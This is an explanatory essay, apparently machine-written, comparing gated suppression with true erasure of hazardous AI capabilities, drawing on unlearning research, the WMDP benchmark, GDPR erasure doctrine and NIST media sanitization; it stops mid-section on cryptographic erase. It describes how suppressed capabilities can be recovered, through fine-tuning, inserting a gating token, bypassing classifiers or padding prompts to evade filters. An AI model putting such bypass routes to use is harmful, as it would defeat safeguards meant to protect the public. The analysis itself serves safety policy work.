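# Gated suppression and true erasure in standards for removing hazardous AI capabilities

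## What is the difference between removing a capability and locking it away?

Capability removal means changing an AI model, or the system around it, so that people can no longer use it for a dangerous kind of task. Governments and laboratories worry most about tasks that would give serious help with mass harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking computer systems. When a developer announces that such a capability is gone, the model may have lost the ability, or it may still have it behind a lock that keeps most people out. A member of the public may see no difference, and both models may get the same score on a safety test. But if the capability is only locked, an employee of the developer or a thief who copies the model could get past the lock and use it.

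### How a language model comes to hold knowledge

A language model is a large mathematical function that predicts what comes next in a text. Its predictions depend on billions of numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge body of text through the model in small pieces called tokens, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Even the small models that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) had 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens. Fine-tuning is a later, shorter round of training on chosen examples, which can teach the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests or do better at a speciality.

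Training does not store each fact in its own place. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) gives the example of Joe Biden being the US president. A model learns this from news articles, books, casual messages and blog posts, all of which change weights that also serve other purposes, so there is no record to find and delete. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer can search and edit the training data like a database, but only before training has mixed it into the weights. The sure way to remove a document's influence is to train a new model from scratch without it. Researchers call this the "gold standard", but it is often too expensive for today's largest models.

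Methods that take less compute, called unlearning, alter a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, so that the model gets worse at predicting it. RMU pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards a random direction while keeping its activity on ordinary text unchanged. In data filtering, the developer removes hazardous material from the training data before training, so the model never learns it.

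### Suppression, gates and erasure

A capability is a model's ability to perform a kind of task, whether or not it does so in ordinary use. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents may still be just as able to answer them. The capability would then be suppressed, meaning that it stays in the weights but something keeps it from showing in the model's behaviour.

A gate controls access to a suppressed capability. It can be a classifier (a separate program that reads requests and replies and blocks some of them), a special token, a switchable module or a credential. Suppression is gated when an authorised party can lift it by opening the gate. Plain refusal training also suppresses capabilities, but it has no gate because nobody built in a way to switch it off.

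Erasure is stronger than gated suppression. A developer has erased a capability when restoring it takes about as much effort as teaching it to a comparable model that never had it.

The term "unlearning" covers a set of methods without specifying whether they remove a capability or suppress it. The survey *SoK* (2025), by Ren, Xing and colleagues, sorts these methods by whether their designers intend removal or suppression, but intention is a poor guide to the result. Gradient ascent is classed as a removal method, yet the survey describes an experiment in which a treated model's internal activity on the "forgotten" material formed a separate cluster, while its activity on retained material and on material it had never seen stayed close together. If the knowledge had been removed, the model should have processed the forgotten material like the never-seen material. Ren and colleagues conclude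 that such a model has learned to recognise the material and produce errors when it comes up, which amounts to suppression.

### Erasure by history and erasure by cost

There are two rival ways to say what erasure is. Ren and colleagues define the goal by history. Write p\* for the output probabilities of a model retrained without the unwanted data, and p for those of the treated model. If D measures the distance between the two, then perfect unlearning means

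D(p, p\*) = 0.

The treated model then answers as if it had never met the data.

The cost definition rests on effort instead. Let C(M) be the relearning cost of a model M: the data, computation or training steps that it takes to bring M up to a chosen level on the hazardous task. Let F be a filtered control, a comparable model trained without the hazardous data. M meets the definition when

C(M) / C(F) ≈ 1.

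Suppose F needs 10,000 training steps and M needs 100. The ratio is 0.01, so most of the capability had remained in M's weights.

A model can meet one of these definitions and fail another. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training set contains no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, so judged by training history, the model is as free of them as it could be. But it still produces a recognisable Mickey Mouse when prompted with the name, because the training set includes people's own photographs of the character. The model needs no relearning to do this.

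A model can also fail a standard based on training history but pass one based on how hard the capability is to relearn. A developer might train a model on hazardous text and later damage the relevant weights so badly that teaching the subject again takes as long as teaching it the first time. Anyone who insists on a clean history would reject that model, though an attacker would get no more from it than from the filtered control. D compares only outputs, so thorough suppression can bring it close to zero while leaving the capability intact.

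Another drawback of relying on training history is that nobody can determine it from the weights. Liu explains this with a result called forging, which shows that two different training sets can produce the same model. In the simplest case, a straight line is fitted to points that already lie on it, and dropping one point leaves the line unchanged. A claim about training history therefore depends on the developer's records.

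For personal data, a definition based on the model's history may still be right, because a person who never consented to the use of her records can object to that use whatever the model can now say. With hazardous capabilities, the harm comes from what someone can get out of the model and how easily, not from the model having once processed a virology paper. A definition based on C(M), the effort needed to recover the capability, is therefore better for this purpose. The standard also needs a minimum value for C(M) as well as the ratio, because matching the filtered control does not make a model safe if the control can already do the dangerous task or can learn it in an afternoon.

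### Why deleting data does not delete a capability

Bogen and colleagues distinguish two goals that are both called "unlearning": removing the influence of particular training data from the weights, and suppressing particular content in the outputs. Their main complaint is that people treat success at either goal as success at both. An output filter leaves the data's influence in place, so it would not satisfy a law that requires the data's removal. Deleting data does not guarantee that the content will stay out of the outputs, as the Mickey Mouse case shows. Neither method controls how people use an innocuous answer, and both can unintentionally damage other knowledge.

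In safety, the main difficulty is deciding what to remove. A developer can identify and delete a document that gives the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. But Bogen and colleagues note that a high-school chemistry curriculum already contains enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules, and few people would want a model that lacked it. Users can also paste the missing information into the prompt and have the model reason about it. Suppression, for its part, requires some part of the system to retain information about the blocked subject, because a filter has to recognise a subject to block it.

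Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, distinguish knowledge from capability. Knowledge, such as a fact or a pattern, is fairly local. A capability comes from many pieces of knowledge working together, possibly from different fields, and is spread more widely through the weights. A model that has lost its knowledge of security exploits might still reconstruct an exploit from basic programming concepts. They therefore think unlearning is most promising for privacy, where the target is an identifiable piece of data, and least able to control capabilities.

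The strength of this argument is uncertain. Barez and colleagues support it mainly with illustrations. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data stayed weak on hazardous biology questions, even though the data still contained plenty of ordinary biology, so the models did not simply reconstruct the hazardous knowledge from harmless facts. But those were small models answering short questions. A much stronger model that can reason for hours has more opportunity to work out what it was never taught.

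Barez and colleagues observe that detailed knowledge of software vulnerabilities is dangerous in some hands and necessary for defenders, which favours controlling access to it over deleting it. But a gate that blocks hazardous answers does not stop a patient user from collecting harmless ones and combining them into something hazardous.

### The WMDP benchmark

Much of the evidence on removal uses a single test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. Li, Pan and colleagues built it with academics and technical consultants for more than $200,000 (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, which *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The *WMDP* page of Inspect Evals, a public collection of model tests, gives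 a typical question that asks which of four named proteins might make a bacterium more harmful.

Li and colleagues based the questions on facts that are precursors to, neighbours of or components of real weapons knowledge, so that publishing the test would not help an attacker. To check that these questions are a good proxy for the dangerous knowledge, they also tested two models on 122 unpublished biology questions that they judged too sensitive to release. Both models scored about the same on the unpublished questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning. In the first version of the paper, unlearning cut the biology score of one model, Zephyr-7B, from 65.5% to 29.3%. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, though it also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology.

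Li and colleagues caution that a model with a high score may know the facts and still be unable to combine them into a plan. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise warns that the chemistry questions measure knowledge in a forced-choice format and do not establish any practical ability to misuse it. Low scores need to be interpreted with at least as much care. Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that the model probably lacks the knowledge, but that inference fails if anything is suppressing the answers.

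A model's score can sometimes be evidence of suppression. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, built a model that refuses hazardous questions unless a special token is present. Its biology score fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, whereas a model that lacked the knowledge and guessed would get about 25%. Refusals count as wrong answers, so a score well below chance suggests that the model is declining to answer.

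Current models score very high on WMDP without safeguards. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports 90.0% on biology, 85.3% on chemistry and 90.1% on cybersecurity with the production safeguards off. With safeguards on, the same model refused every dangerous request in xAI's internal biology and chemistry suites, because refusal training and filters block access to knowledge the model still has.

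### Five parties and four models

Whether locking a capability away is enough depends on who is trying to unlock it. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that a company whose model may have dangerous abilities must prevent both misuse through its own service and theft of the weights. A removal standard needs to divide these threats into more specific categories.

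- An ordinary user sends text to the model and reads the replies. Li and colleagues assume an attacker of roughly this kind, who sees outputs and their probabilities and nothing of the model's interior.
- A user allowed to fine-tune also submits training examples. The developer runs the training on its own machines and can inspect what comes in.
- An insider works for the developer and may be able to reach the weights, the gate, older saved copies and the training data.
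- A thief has copied the weights and can run or retrain the model unsupervised.
- A downloader of an open-weight model can do everything the thief can, lawfully and with the documentation to hand. The developer cannot call the copies back.

Suppose four models all score about 25% on WMDP when a tester queries them through the public service and replaces each refusal or blocked reply with a random guess. The first was trained on filtered data, the second underwent unlearning by RMU, the third has a token gate like the one Lee and colleagues built, and the fourth has unaltered weights and an outside classifier.

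| | Data filtering | Unlearning | Token gate | Outside classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Help with hazardous text that the user supplies | Mostly wrong answers, some with usable detail | Mostly refusals | Blocked replies, apart from requests that slip past |
| User allowed to fine-tune | What long training on hazardous text can teach | Much of the capability after short training | Probably much of it after short training | The full capability, with the classifier still reading the replies |
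| Insider | The discarded documents and any unfiltered sister model | The copy saved before unlearning | Everything, by inserting the token | Everything, by going round the classifier |
| Thief of the weights | What long training can teach, with no one watching | Much of the capability after short training | Everything, by finding the token or by short training | Everything, at once |
| Downloader | The same as the thief | The same as the thief | The same as the thief | The same as the thief |

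Even ordinary users get somewhat different results from each model. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use hazardous information placed in the prompt, for instance by a search tool. When Lee and colleagues removed the answer options and had models write their own answers, the RMU model almost never refused, but about nine in ten of its answers were wrong. Even so, at least one of three AI judges found actionable detail in 13.8% of its responses, right or wrong, compared with 6.9% for the token-gated model and 45.0% for the untreated one. Typing the secret token into a question did not help the user. Refusals rose slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%, perhaps because in training the token came directly before the answer and never inside the question.

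The models differ more when an attacker can fine-tune them. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile training, while earlier safeguards usually failed within several hundred. Lee and colleagues did not test their gate against fine-tuning, but they deliberately trained the hazardous answers into the weights, so a short fine-tuning run would probably recover them. An external classifier may protect against fine-tuning better than unlearning does, because it still checks the retrained model's output.

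All four developers are vulnerable to an insider. Filtering leaves no gate for an insider to open, but the developer still has documents sorted by hazard and perhaps an unfiltered model trained for comparison, like the one O'Brien and colleagues trained. Li and colleagues propose serving the original, unrestricted model to approved users such as virologists, which requires the developer to keep that model.

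Once the weights are released, the token gate and the classifier offer almost no protection. Lee and colleagues' design assumes that the provider controls the serving software, and it doesn't cover an adversary who has the weights. A classifier is separate from the weights, and Bogen and colleagues note that whoever deploys an open-weight model has to add such filters again. The downloader's row in the table is the same as the thief's, but the consequences are worse, because one person who restores the capability can post the result for everybody else. Relearning the capability must therefore take more resources than even the most determined downloader has.

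## What does data-protection law accept as erasure?

Data-protection authorities have spent years deciding when information that still exists somewhere can count as erased. They work mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, and the United Kingdom has its own version. Article 17 gives people the right to have an organisation erase data about them on certain grounds. The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists these grounds, which include that the organisation no longer needs the data, that the person has withdrawn consent, or that the organisation has used the data unlawfully. But an employer can refuse to erase salary details that it must report to the tax authority, and there are exceptions for free expression, public health and some research.

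Article 17 does not define erasure. Article 18 provides a weaker measure, restriction of processing, under which the organisation keeps the data but stops using them. A person can demand this, for instance, while the organisation checks whether the data are accurate or when she needs them for a legal claim. The organisation may still use restricted data with her consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights or for an important public interest.

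The ICO's law-enforcement guidance, *The right to erasure and the right to restriction*, lists passwords and other access controls as ways to restrict data. In its example, a local authority investigating benefit fraud has received the wrong age for the suspect. The authority should keep the incorrect record but use it only as evidence of how it ran the investigation.

In the GDPR's terms, gating a capability is a form of restriction, because the developer keeps it and allows only approved uses.

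### Data put "beyond use"

The ICO has gone a long way towards treating data that an organisation still holds as if they were gone. In 2012 it issued guidance for organisations that had trouble deleting. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, explained that many computer systems at the time had no delete function, only a procedure for moving records out of the live database into an archive. The ICO said that it would take no action over such data if the organisation had put them "beyond use". Pinsent Masons' *Firms do not always need to delete personal data*, a law firm's report on the guidance, gives the four conditions:

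- The organisation cannot use the data, or will not try to, in any way that affects the person.
- It gives no other organisation access to them.
- It surrounds them with appropriate security.
- It commits to deleting them permanently if that becomes possible.

An organisation that met all four conditions could leave the data out when a person asked to see their file. A court could still order the organisation to produce the data, so the ICO was not claiming that the data no longer existed.

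The guidance also covers cases where an organisation cannot delete one person's record without deleting other people's records in the same batch. The ICO accepted that the organisation might then keep the whole batch, though the law might forbid it to use that one record as live information. Developers of language models face an extreme version of this problem, because the same weights store hazardous knowledge and nearly everything else the model has learned.

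But the ICO did not extend this tolerance to every archive. According to Technology Law Dispatch's *The UK Information Commissioner's Office issues new guidance* (2012), the ICO saw a "significant difference" between deleting information irretrievably and archiving it in a structured, retrievable way, and it wanted organisations to treat archived data like live data. This counts against accepting a token gate as erasure, because the gate is designed to allow orderly retrieval.

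Luke Scanlon, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, doubted the first condition. The ICO would accept a company's undertaking that it "will not attempt" to use the data, but he expected other regulators to take a very different view. He also asked what a company must do to show it would keep its word, which the guidance did not explain.

The ICO still applies the idea to backups. An organisation may erase a record from its live system immediately but keep the backup copy until it is next due to be overwritten. Until then, the organisation must not use the copy for any other purpose, and it must tell the person clearly what will happen to the copy.

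The law around the doctrine has changed since 2012. The original guidance interpreted the Data Protection Act 1998, which Parliament has replaced. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then amended the current rules, and Boys & Maughan's *ICO Updates Guidance on the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* reports that all of the Act's data-protection provisions were in force by 19 June 2026. Under the ICO's law-enforcement guidance, which the ICO put under review because of the Act, organisations should put data beyond use only where deletion is technically impossible. The ICO's *Disposal and deletion*, an audit toolkit with a notice that the new provisions are in force, keeps the same order of preference. It expects organisations to delete records on schedule, move them out of reach where they cannot delete them, and report a failure to delete on schedule as an incident.

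Information Rights and Wrongs' *Extension to right to erasure* describes regulations of 31 March 2026 that brought in a new ground for erasure under Article 17, for data that an organisation processed because of certain malicious allegations. This gives more people the right to demand erasure but does not change what an organisation must do to achieve it.

### A gated model under the four conditions

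Most gated models would fail the first condition, because a gate exists so that someone, such as an approved virologist, can use the knowledge behind it. A developer could promise never to open the gate, but then it would have little reason to build one. It could instead destroy the only key, as security engineers do with encrypted disks in a process called cryptographic erase. However, a token gate does not encrypt the weights, so someone could still recover the knowledge by fine-tuning even if the token were lost.

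A model is also harder to leave alone than a backup tape, because the weights that hold the hazardous knowledge are part of a product that people use all day, and a request that gets past the gate can bring the knowledge out. The ICO's tolerance for batches assumes that the organisation can use the rest of the batch without using the record it should have deleted. A developer would have to show that its gate keeps the hazardous knowledge out of use while people use the rest of the model.

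Whether the model meets the second condition depends on who gets access. If a developer runs the model on its own machines and lets no outsider through the gate, other organisations have access to the model but ordinarily not to the hazardous capability. Once the developer admits an outside virology laboratory, the model no longer meets the condition as written. If the developer publishes the weights, the model cannot meet it.

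Security is easier to provide, at least for a closed model. The developer has to guard the weights, the credentials that open the gate and any copies saved before it added the gate. A capable thief would be hard to stop, but the condition requires only appropriate security, and gated models are no harder to protect than other valuable secrets.

Data-protection doctrine gives some support for accepting a gate until a fixed date if the developer has committed to deletion. Such a developer cannot cleanly remove the capability from its current model, but will filter the training data for the next model and then withdraw the old one. If nobody opens the gate in the meantime, the gated capability is like a backup waiting to be overwritten on schedule. The comparison does not fit a developer that plans to serve approved users through the gate indefinitely and delete nothing.

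### Anonymised customers and delisted links

In December 2018 the Austrian data-protection authority had to decide whether an insurance company had erased a former customer's data. The company had deleted his email address, his telephone number and its offers to him. It kept information on his past contracts, but replaced his name and address with those of "Max Mustermann", a German placeholder name like John Doe, and left the gender and date of birth the same. The customer complained that anonymisation can sometimes be undone and that he had a right to have the data destroyed.

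The authority sided with the company. Wolf Theiss' *Austrian GDPR-tracker*, a law firm's note on the case, sets out the reasoning. The GDPR lists erasure and destruction as separate forms of processing, so erasing data need not mean destroying them, and the organisation may choose its method. But the method must ensure that neither the organisation nor anyone else can restore the link to the person without "disproportionate effort". LHR's *GDPR*, another law firm's account, adds that the authority did not demand complete irreversibility, so the erasure would still have been sufficient even if a new technique later made reconstruction possible.

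datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law, defends this result on principle. Data-protection law is there to protect people, so its claim on a set of data ends when nobody can connect the data with a person. An organisation could collect the same anonymous data afresh without any duties under that law, and it would be odd to forbid it to keep them.

The Austrian test is close to defining erasure by how hard a capability is to relearn, since both depend on the effort needed to get the information back. The test also counts the organisation's own effort, so a developer that can restore a capability with one token would fail, however well the gate holds against outsiders. In advice that is not part of the authority's ruling, both law firms apply the same reasoning to ordinary databases. Wolf Theiss thinks it should not be enough to reorganise data so that nobody can look it up directly, and LHR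 says that only blocking access does not satisfy a request for erasure. The authority was fairly lenient on the facts, because a gender, a date of birth and an insurance history may be enough to identify someone.

Its relaxed view of future techniques suits an insurer better than an AI developer. The insurer still had the files and planned to destroy the rest by March 2019, whereas a developer that has released a model's weights cannot take them back when someone invents an easier way to recover the suppressed capability.

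Courts have accepted something much weaker than anonymisation from search engines. In *Google Spain* (2014), a case under the law that preceded the GDPR, Mario Costeja González objected that a search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the forced sale of his property to recover social-security debts. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a search engine must sometimes remove such links from the results for a person's name, even if the newspaper published the notices lawfully and keeps them online. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the same court held that EU law did not require Google to delist links on every version of its search engine worldwide.

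Delisting is suppression, since the page stays where it was and other search terms may still lead to it. It was an adequate remedy because most of the harm came from casual searchers, such as an employer or a neighbour who typed in the name and saw the old debt first. A determined researcher could still find the notice in the newspaper's archive, but one such reader would do little damage. With a hazardous capability, the determined user is the main danger, so a gate that stops many curious people but lets through one competent attacker has failed at its most important purpose.

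### When a model contains personal data

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, considered how these rules apply to trained models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain aspects of data protection* (2024). The Board's view is that a model can contain personal data even though it has no rows or records, because information from the training set may remain "absorbed" in the weights and someone may be able to extract it.

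A model trained on personal data falls outside the GDPR only if it is anonymous. For the EDPB, this means there must be an insignificant likelihood of someone extracting a person's data directly from the model or obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The authority must consider all the means that the developer or another person is reasonably likely to use, including attempts by people who were never meant to have access. These means depend on the time and money needed, the technology available and how it is developing.

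The Board observes that controls on a model's outputs can make personal data harder to obtain through queries without affecting someone who works directly on the weights. It does give some credit for restricted access, because the attacks that are reasonably likely against an internal model, which only employees can reach, differ from those against a public one. An authority may therefore require different levels of testing for the two. A token gate would still be hard to defend as anonymisation, since the developer can open it at any time.

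The Board also treats a model's resistance to widely known attacks as evidence only that it resists those attacks. The developer has to document its measures and tests. If the authority cannot confirm from the documents that the measures were effective, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. A standard for removing capabilities should likewise put the burden of proof on the party claiming removal.

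Suppose a developer trains a model on data it had no right to use and afterwards makes the model anonymous. In the Board's view, an authority can still act against the unlawful training. But if the developer demonstrates that operating the model no longer involves personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, despite the earlier breach.

Where personal data remain in the model, an authority can fine the developer, temporarily limit the processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that is impossible, it can order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model, or both, if this is proportionate. It may consider the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the breach, the cost and feasibility of the measure, and whether retraining would correct the problem.

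### Retraining or filtering

In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), the French regulator CNIL recommends retraining as the most effective response when a person asks a developer to erase her data from a model, because it removes the data from the model itself. Where retraining would be disproportionate, the developer may filter the system's outputs instead, but must demonstrate that the filters are effective and robust, meaning that they "cannot be circumvented".

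A developer can also use filters temporarily. It normally has one month to respond to an erasure request, and up to two more in complex cases. It can collect requests and handle them together in a periodic retraining, using filters in the meantime if the next retraining is too far off. It then has to give its users the new version, if necessary with a contract that forbids them from using the old one.

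The CNIL illustrates the balance with two examples. In the first, a public figure asks to be removed from a large language model that was trained on many public sources and gives correct information about the roles of certain public figures. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse. In the second, a model for insurance companies reveals the financial settlement of a person's claim in response to certain questions, and the developer must in principle offer a solution. The CNIL adds that if unlearning methods improve, developers may have to grant requests they can now refuse.

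A companion sheet, CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), distinguishes the model from the system built around it. Even if a model contains personal data, the system's safeguards may be strong enough that using the system falls outside the GDPR. The provider must always support such a claim with the results of attacks on the system. The model itself remains subject to the GDPR, so anyone who takes it out of the system takes on legal duties. Limiting access may reduce the likelihood of data extraction, but CNIL warns that this does not automatically make that likelihood insignificant.

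The CNIL accepts filters because the alternative may cost too much, but filters are still not erasure. It says they deal with some of a model's effects "without deleting data from the model itself". By the same reasoning, a developer with a well-tested gate could claim that its service does not provide a hazardous capability, but not that its model has lost the capability.

Hutson, Whitney and Conrad take a similar view in *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 law review article. They divide unlearning methods into three families. Structural removal retrains all or part of the model without the data. Approximate retraining adjusts the finished model and leaves traces behind. Output suppression, in which they include filters and refusal training, achieves "only behavioral concealment, not true deletion". They think regulators who read the right to erasure literally can rely only on structural removal or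 methods with a mathematical guarantee.

Hutson and colleagues consider structural removal the only defence that remains credible if the model leaks, and say that output suppression depends on cooperative users. They cite a study in which researchers got past several commercial filters, including ones from Microsoft and Meta, partly by inserting extra characters into prompts. If those results are typical, few filters would meet the CNIL's condition that nobody can circumvent them. Methods that need less computing are still tempting. Hutson and colleagues cite an experiment that used about one hour of computing on a graphics processor to make a seven-billion-parameter model forget the Harry Potter books, whereas the original training had taken 184,000 such hours. A new filter takes even less computing, and a company can install it within minutes.

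Hutson and colleagues want regulators to match the remedy to the harm, from targeted unlearning for lesser breaches up to deletion of the whole model, rather than always demand the most thorough method. They also recommend combining methods. For example, a developer might use certified unlearning to comply with a court order and filters for everyday safety. They object to treating a filter alone as compliance with a duty to delete.

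### Orders to delete a model

The United States has no general federal right to erasure, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has ordered companies to delete models. Everalbum had used photographs that customers stored in its app to develop face recognition. The FTC's 2021 settlement required the company to delete the resulting models and algorithms, as well as photographs it should not have kept. In *Destruction Emerges as a Powerful Enforcement Measure for AI*, the lawyers Feigelson, Gesser and colleagues took one FTC decision as a sign that regulators would be willing to have a flawed model scrapped entirely.

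This remedy is usually called algorithmic disgorgement, after the legal term for giving up the profits of wrongdoing. A gate would not satisfy it, because a company that locked the model away would still own something valuable that it had obtained by deceiving its customers, whether or not the model could hurt anyone. Deletion may not be enough either. Hutson and colleagues point out that deleting the original model does not affect smaller models already distilled from it or other products it has been built into. Deletion would also leave in place any hazardous capability that had passed into a derived model.

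The FTC seems to have become less keen on the remedy. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that people see deletion of data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures". He ruled nothing out but wanted a remedy that would "actually solve the problem". He spoke on the day the FTC settled with the dating companies OkCupid and Match over allegedly deceptive data practices.

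Another FTC order came closer to regulating a capability. Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could produce consumer reviews, and the FTC argued that this gave other people the means to deceive. According to JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*, the company agreed not to offer any AI service "capable of generating" reviews or testimonials. Taken literally, this would cover almost any general-purpose language model. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that the agency found that the order unduly burdened innovation, and that a senior FTC official objected to condemning a technology merely because someone might misuse it.

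The Rytr order concerned fake reviews, so what happened to it is weak evidence of how a regulator would treat help with biological weapons. But it illustrates how a ban on being "capable" of a common task covers far too much unless the rule also specifies the task, the level of performance and the effort someone may spend on getting the model to do it.

### From personal data to hazardous capabilities

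The tests that the Austrian authority and the EDPB use would need to be much stricter for hazardous capabilities. How much effort is disproportionate depends on what the effort would gain. Hardly anyone would spend a hundred thousand dollars to identify the former customer behind "Max Mustermann", but a group that wanted a weapon might consider that sum worthwhile. What counts as an insignificant likelihood also depends on the possible harm, so a one-in-a-thousand chance may be tolerable if a model could reveal an old address but not if it could enable an epidemic.

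Proportionality also works differently for hazardous capabilities. When the CNIL lets a developer refuse a public figure's request, it weighs one person's interest against the cost of retraining. A biological or computer attack could harm a great many third parties who have made no request and do not know that the model exists, so the same cost may not excuse the developer. These people cannot be expected to complain, so a regulator has to act on its own initiative, which the EDPB confirms data-protection authorities may do.

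A developer could reply that vaccine researchers and network defenders need the same knowledge, and that their interests count too. Article 17 accommodates such interests by exempting records kept for public health or research from the right to erasure, but the exempt records do not count as erased. A safety regulator could likewise permit a gated capability for its benefits without letting the developer report it as removed.

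The hardest difference to reconcile is in what the developer has to remove. A request under Article 17 concerns a particular person, whose name the developer can search for. Even so, the CNIL thinks that developers currently cannot generally identify everything a model has memorised about someone unless that person supplies more information. A hazardous capability has no equivalent identifier. A model that has lost every trace of a private address usually cannot work it out, but it may be able to rebuild a lost capability from ordinary chemistry or programming.

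## When does security engineering treat locked data as deleted?

Engineers who wipe old storage devices also judge deletion by the effort needed to reverse it, which they can calculate for some methods. Their main American reference is Special Publication 800-88 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its second revision, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), defines sanitization as a process that makes access to the data on a medium "infeasible for a given level of effort".

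The definition does not set the level, so an organisation has to consider who might want the data, what those people could spend and how long the data will stay sensitive. A wiped laptop may be safe to sell to a student but not to leave where a foreign intelligence service can collect it.

### Clear, purge and destroy

The standard has three methods of sanitization: clear, purge and destroy. Clearing protects against someone who uses the device in the ordinary way. It usually involves writing harmless data over every location the user can reach. In the public draft of July 2025, Chandramouli and Hibbard also accept a factory reset on devices such as basic phones. The reset may delete only the pointers to the files, but that is enough if the device's interface offers no way to recover the files.

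Clearing can leave a lot of data behind. The draft gives the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical memory, but the user can address only 900 of them. The drive keeps the rest in reserve and moves data around to spread the wear, so overwriting the 900 gigabytes may leave user data in the other 124.

Purging has to withstand "state-of-the-art laboratory techniques", which Chandramouli and Hibbard assume an adversary such as a national government has. SNIA (2024), a storage-industry association, explains that purged data must stay unrecoverable even if someone takes the device apart and reads the memory at a low level. The device usually purges its own data when it receives a special command. It may overwrite or erase every block, including reserve blocks, or destroy an encryption key. The owner can generally use the device again afterwards.

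Destroying a medium meets the same laboratory test and also leaves it unable to store anything. Melting, burning and dissolving in acid all qualify. Shooting a hole through a drive does not, because a laboratory may still be able to read the undamaged parts. The draft advises against shredding for all but the least sensitive data, because even a small fragment of a modern device can hold a lot of data. Connolly's *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, a guide from the erasure company Blancco, reports that the final version no longer counts degaussing, which wipes a disk with a strong magnetic field, as destruction.

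The right method depends on how sensitive the data are and whether the device will leave the organisation. Connolly explains that the final version prefers purging to clearing where possible. It advises purging for devices that stay inside the organisation, and destruction for devices that leave it after holding highly sensitive data.

For a language model, refusal training resembles clearing. It protects against a person who types questions into the ordinary interface, but someone who can fine-tune the weights is more like the laboratory that purging has to defeat. A developer that has tested its model only with prompts has evidence of clearing the capability but not of purging it. Publishing the weights is like letting the device leave the building. A developer following the advice for highly sensitive data would withhold that model and train another to release.

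Chandramouli and Hibbard also prefer wiping a whole device to wiping part of it, because sensitive data may have spread beyond where the owner thinks it is. They consider partial sanitization better than nothing and accept it in some cases, such as when one of several customers sharing a drive leaves. Unlearning is an especially difficult kind of partial sanitization, because a model has no partitions and the developer does not know exactly which weights to wipe.

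### Verification and validation

A wiping program can finish without an error and still leave the data behind, so Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish verification from validation. Verification means checking whether the operation completed, by reading the tool's status report, looking for errors or inspecting the remains of a shredded disk. Whether the operation got rid of the data is a matter for validation, which ends with a decision to accept the result or try again, perhaps with a stronger method.

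The draft describes several operations that would complete normally but fail validation. An operator might degauss a solid-state drive, whose flash memory a magnetic field does not wipe. A shredder might cut an optical disc into pieces 50% larger than the organisation allows. A program might overwrite everything the user can reach on a drive but miss a large hidden reserve.

The organisation then completes a certificate for each device, recording the make and serial number, the method and technique, the tool and its version, and the names of the people who did the checks. But the draft does not require anyone to read back the drive's contents after clearing or purging, unless the organisation has its own rule. This puts a lot of trust in the manufacturer. Chandramouli and Hibbard acknowledge that users may find it difficult or impossible to know how a device carries out its wipe command.

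An unlearning run can pass verification in the same way. The developer can confirm that the algorithm ran for the planned number of steps and that the model's score on hazardous questions fell. Validating the result requires a serious attempt to recover the capability.

### Cryptographic erase step by step

Cryptographic erase leaves every bit of the data on the drive, yet NIST classes it as a form of purging. It is therefore the best precedent for accepting gated suppression as removal, since it rules out the simple objection that information cannot be gone if it is still stored. It works as follows on a self-encrypting drive, which has encryption built into its hardware:

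1. Before the drive stores any data, its controller generates a long random number, the media encryption key.
2. The drive encrypts everything on its way in, so the memory chips hold only ciphertext, the scrambled form.
3. The drive stores the key, often after encrypting it with a second key. Engineers call this wrapping. If the second key comes from the user's password, the user can change the password without making the drive encrypt all the data again.
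4. To erase the data, the drive overwrites the media encryption key, or the key that wraps it, with zeros or random bits.
5. The ciphertext stays where it was, but nobody can turn it back into readable data without finding the key.

The erase takes a fraction of a second however large the drive is. For cloud storage it may be the only practical method, because the customer cannot access the physical disks to overwrite or shred them.

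NIST's glossary entry for *CE* (cryptographic erase) covers destroying "one or more keys" that keep the data confidential. An older definition there mentions only the media encryption key. Under the newer wording, destroying a wrapping key can be enough, provided that nobody has another way to get the key it encrypts.

Chandramouli and Hibbard give a simple rule for how much protection this provides. If strength is measured in bits, so that each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, then

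effort to recover the data = min(strength of the key, strength of the cipher).

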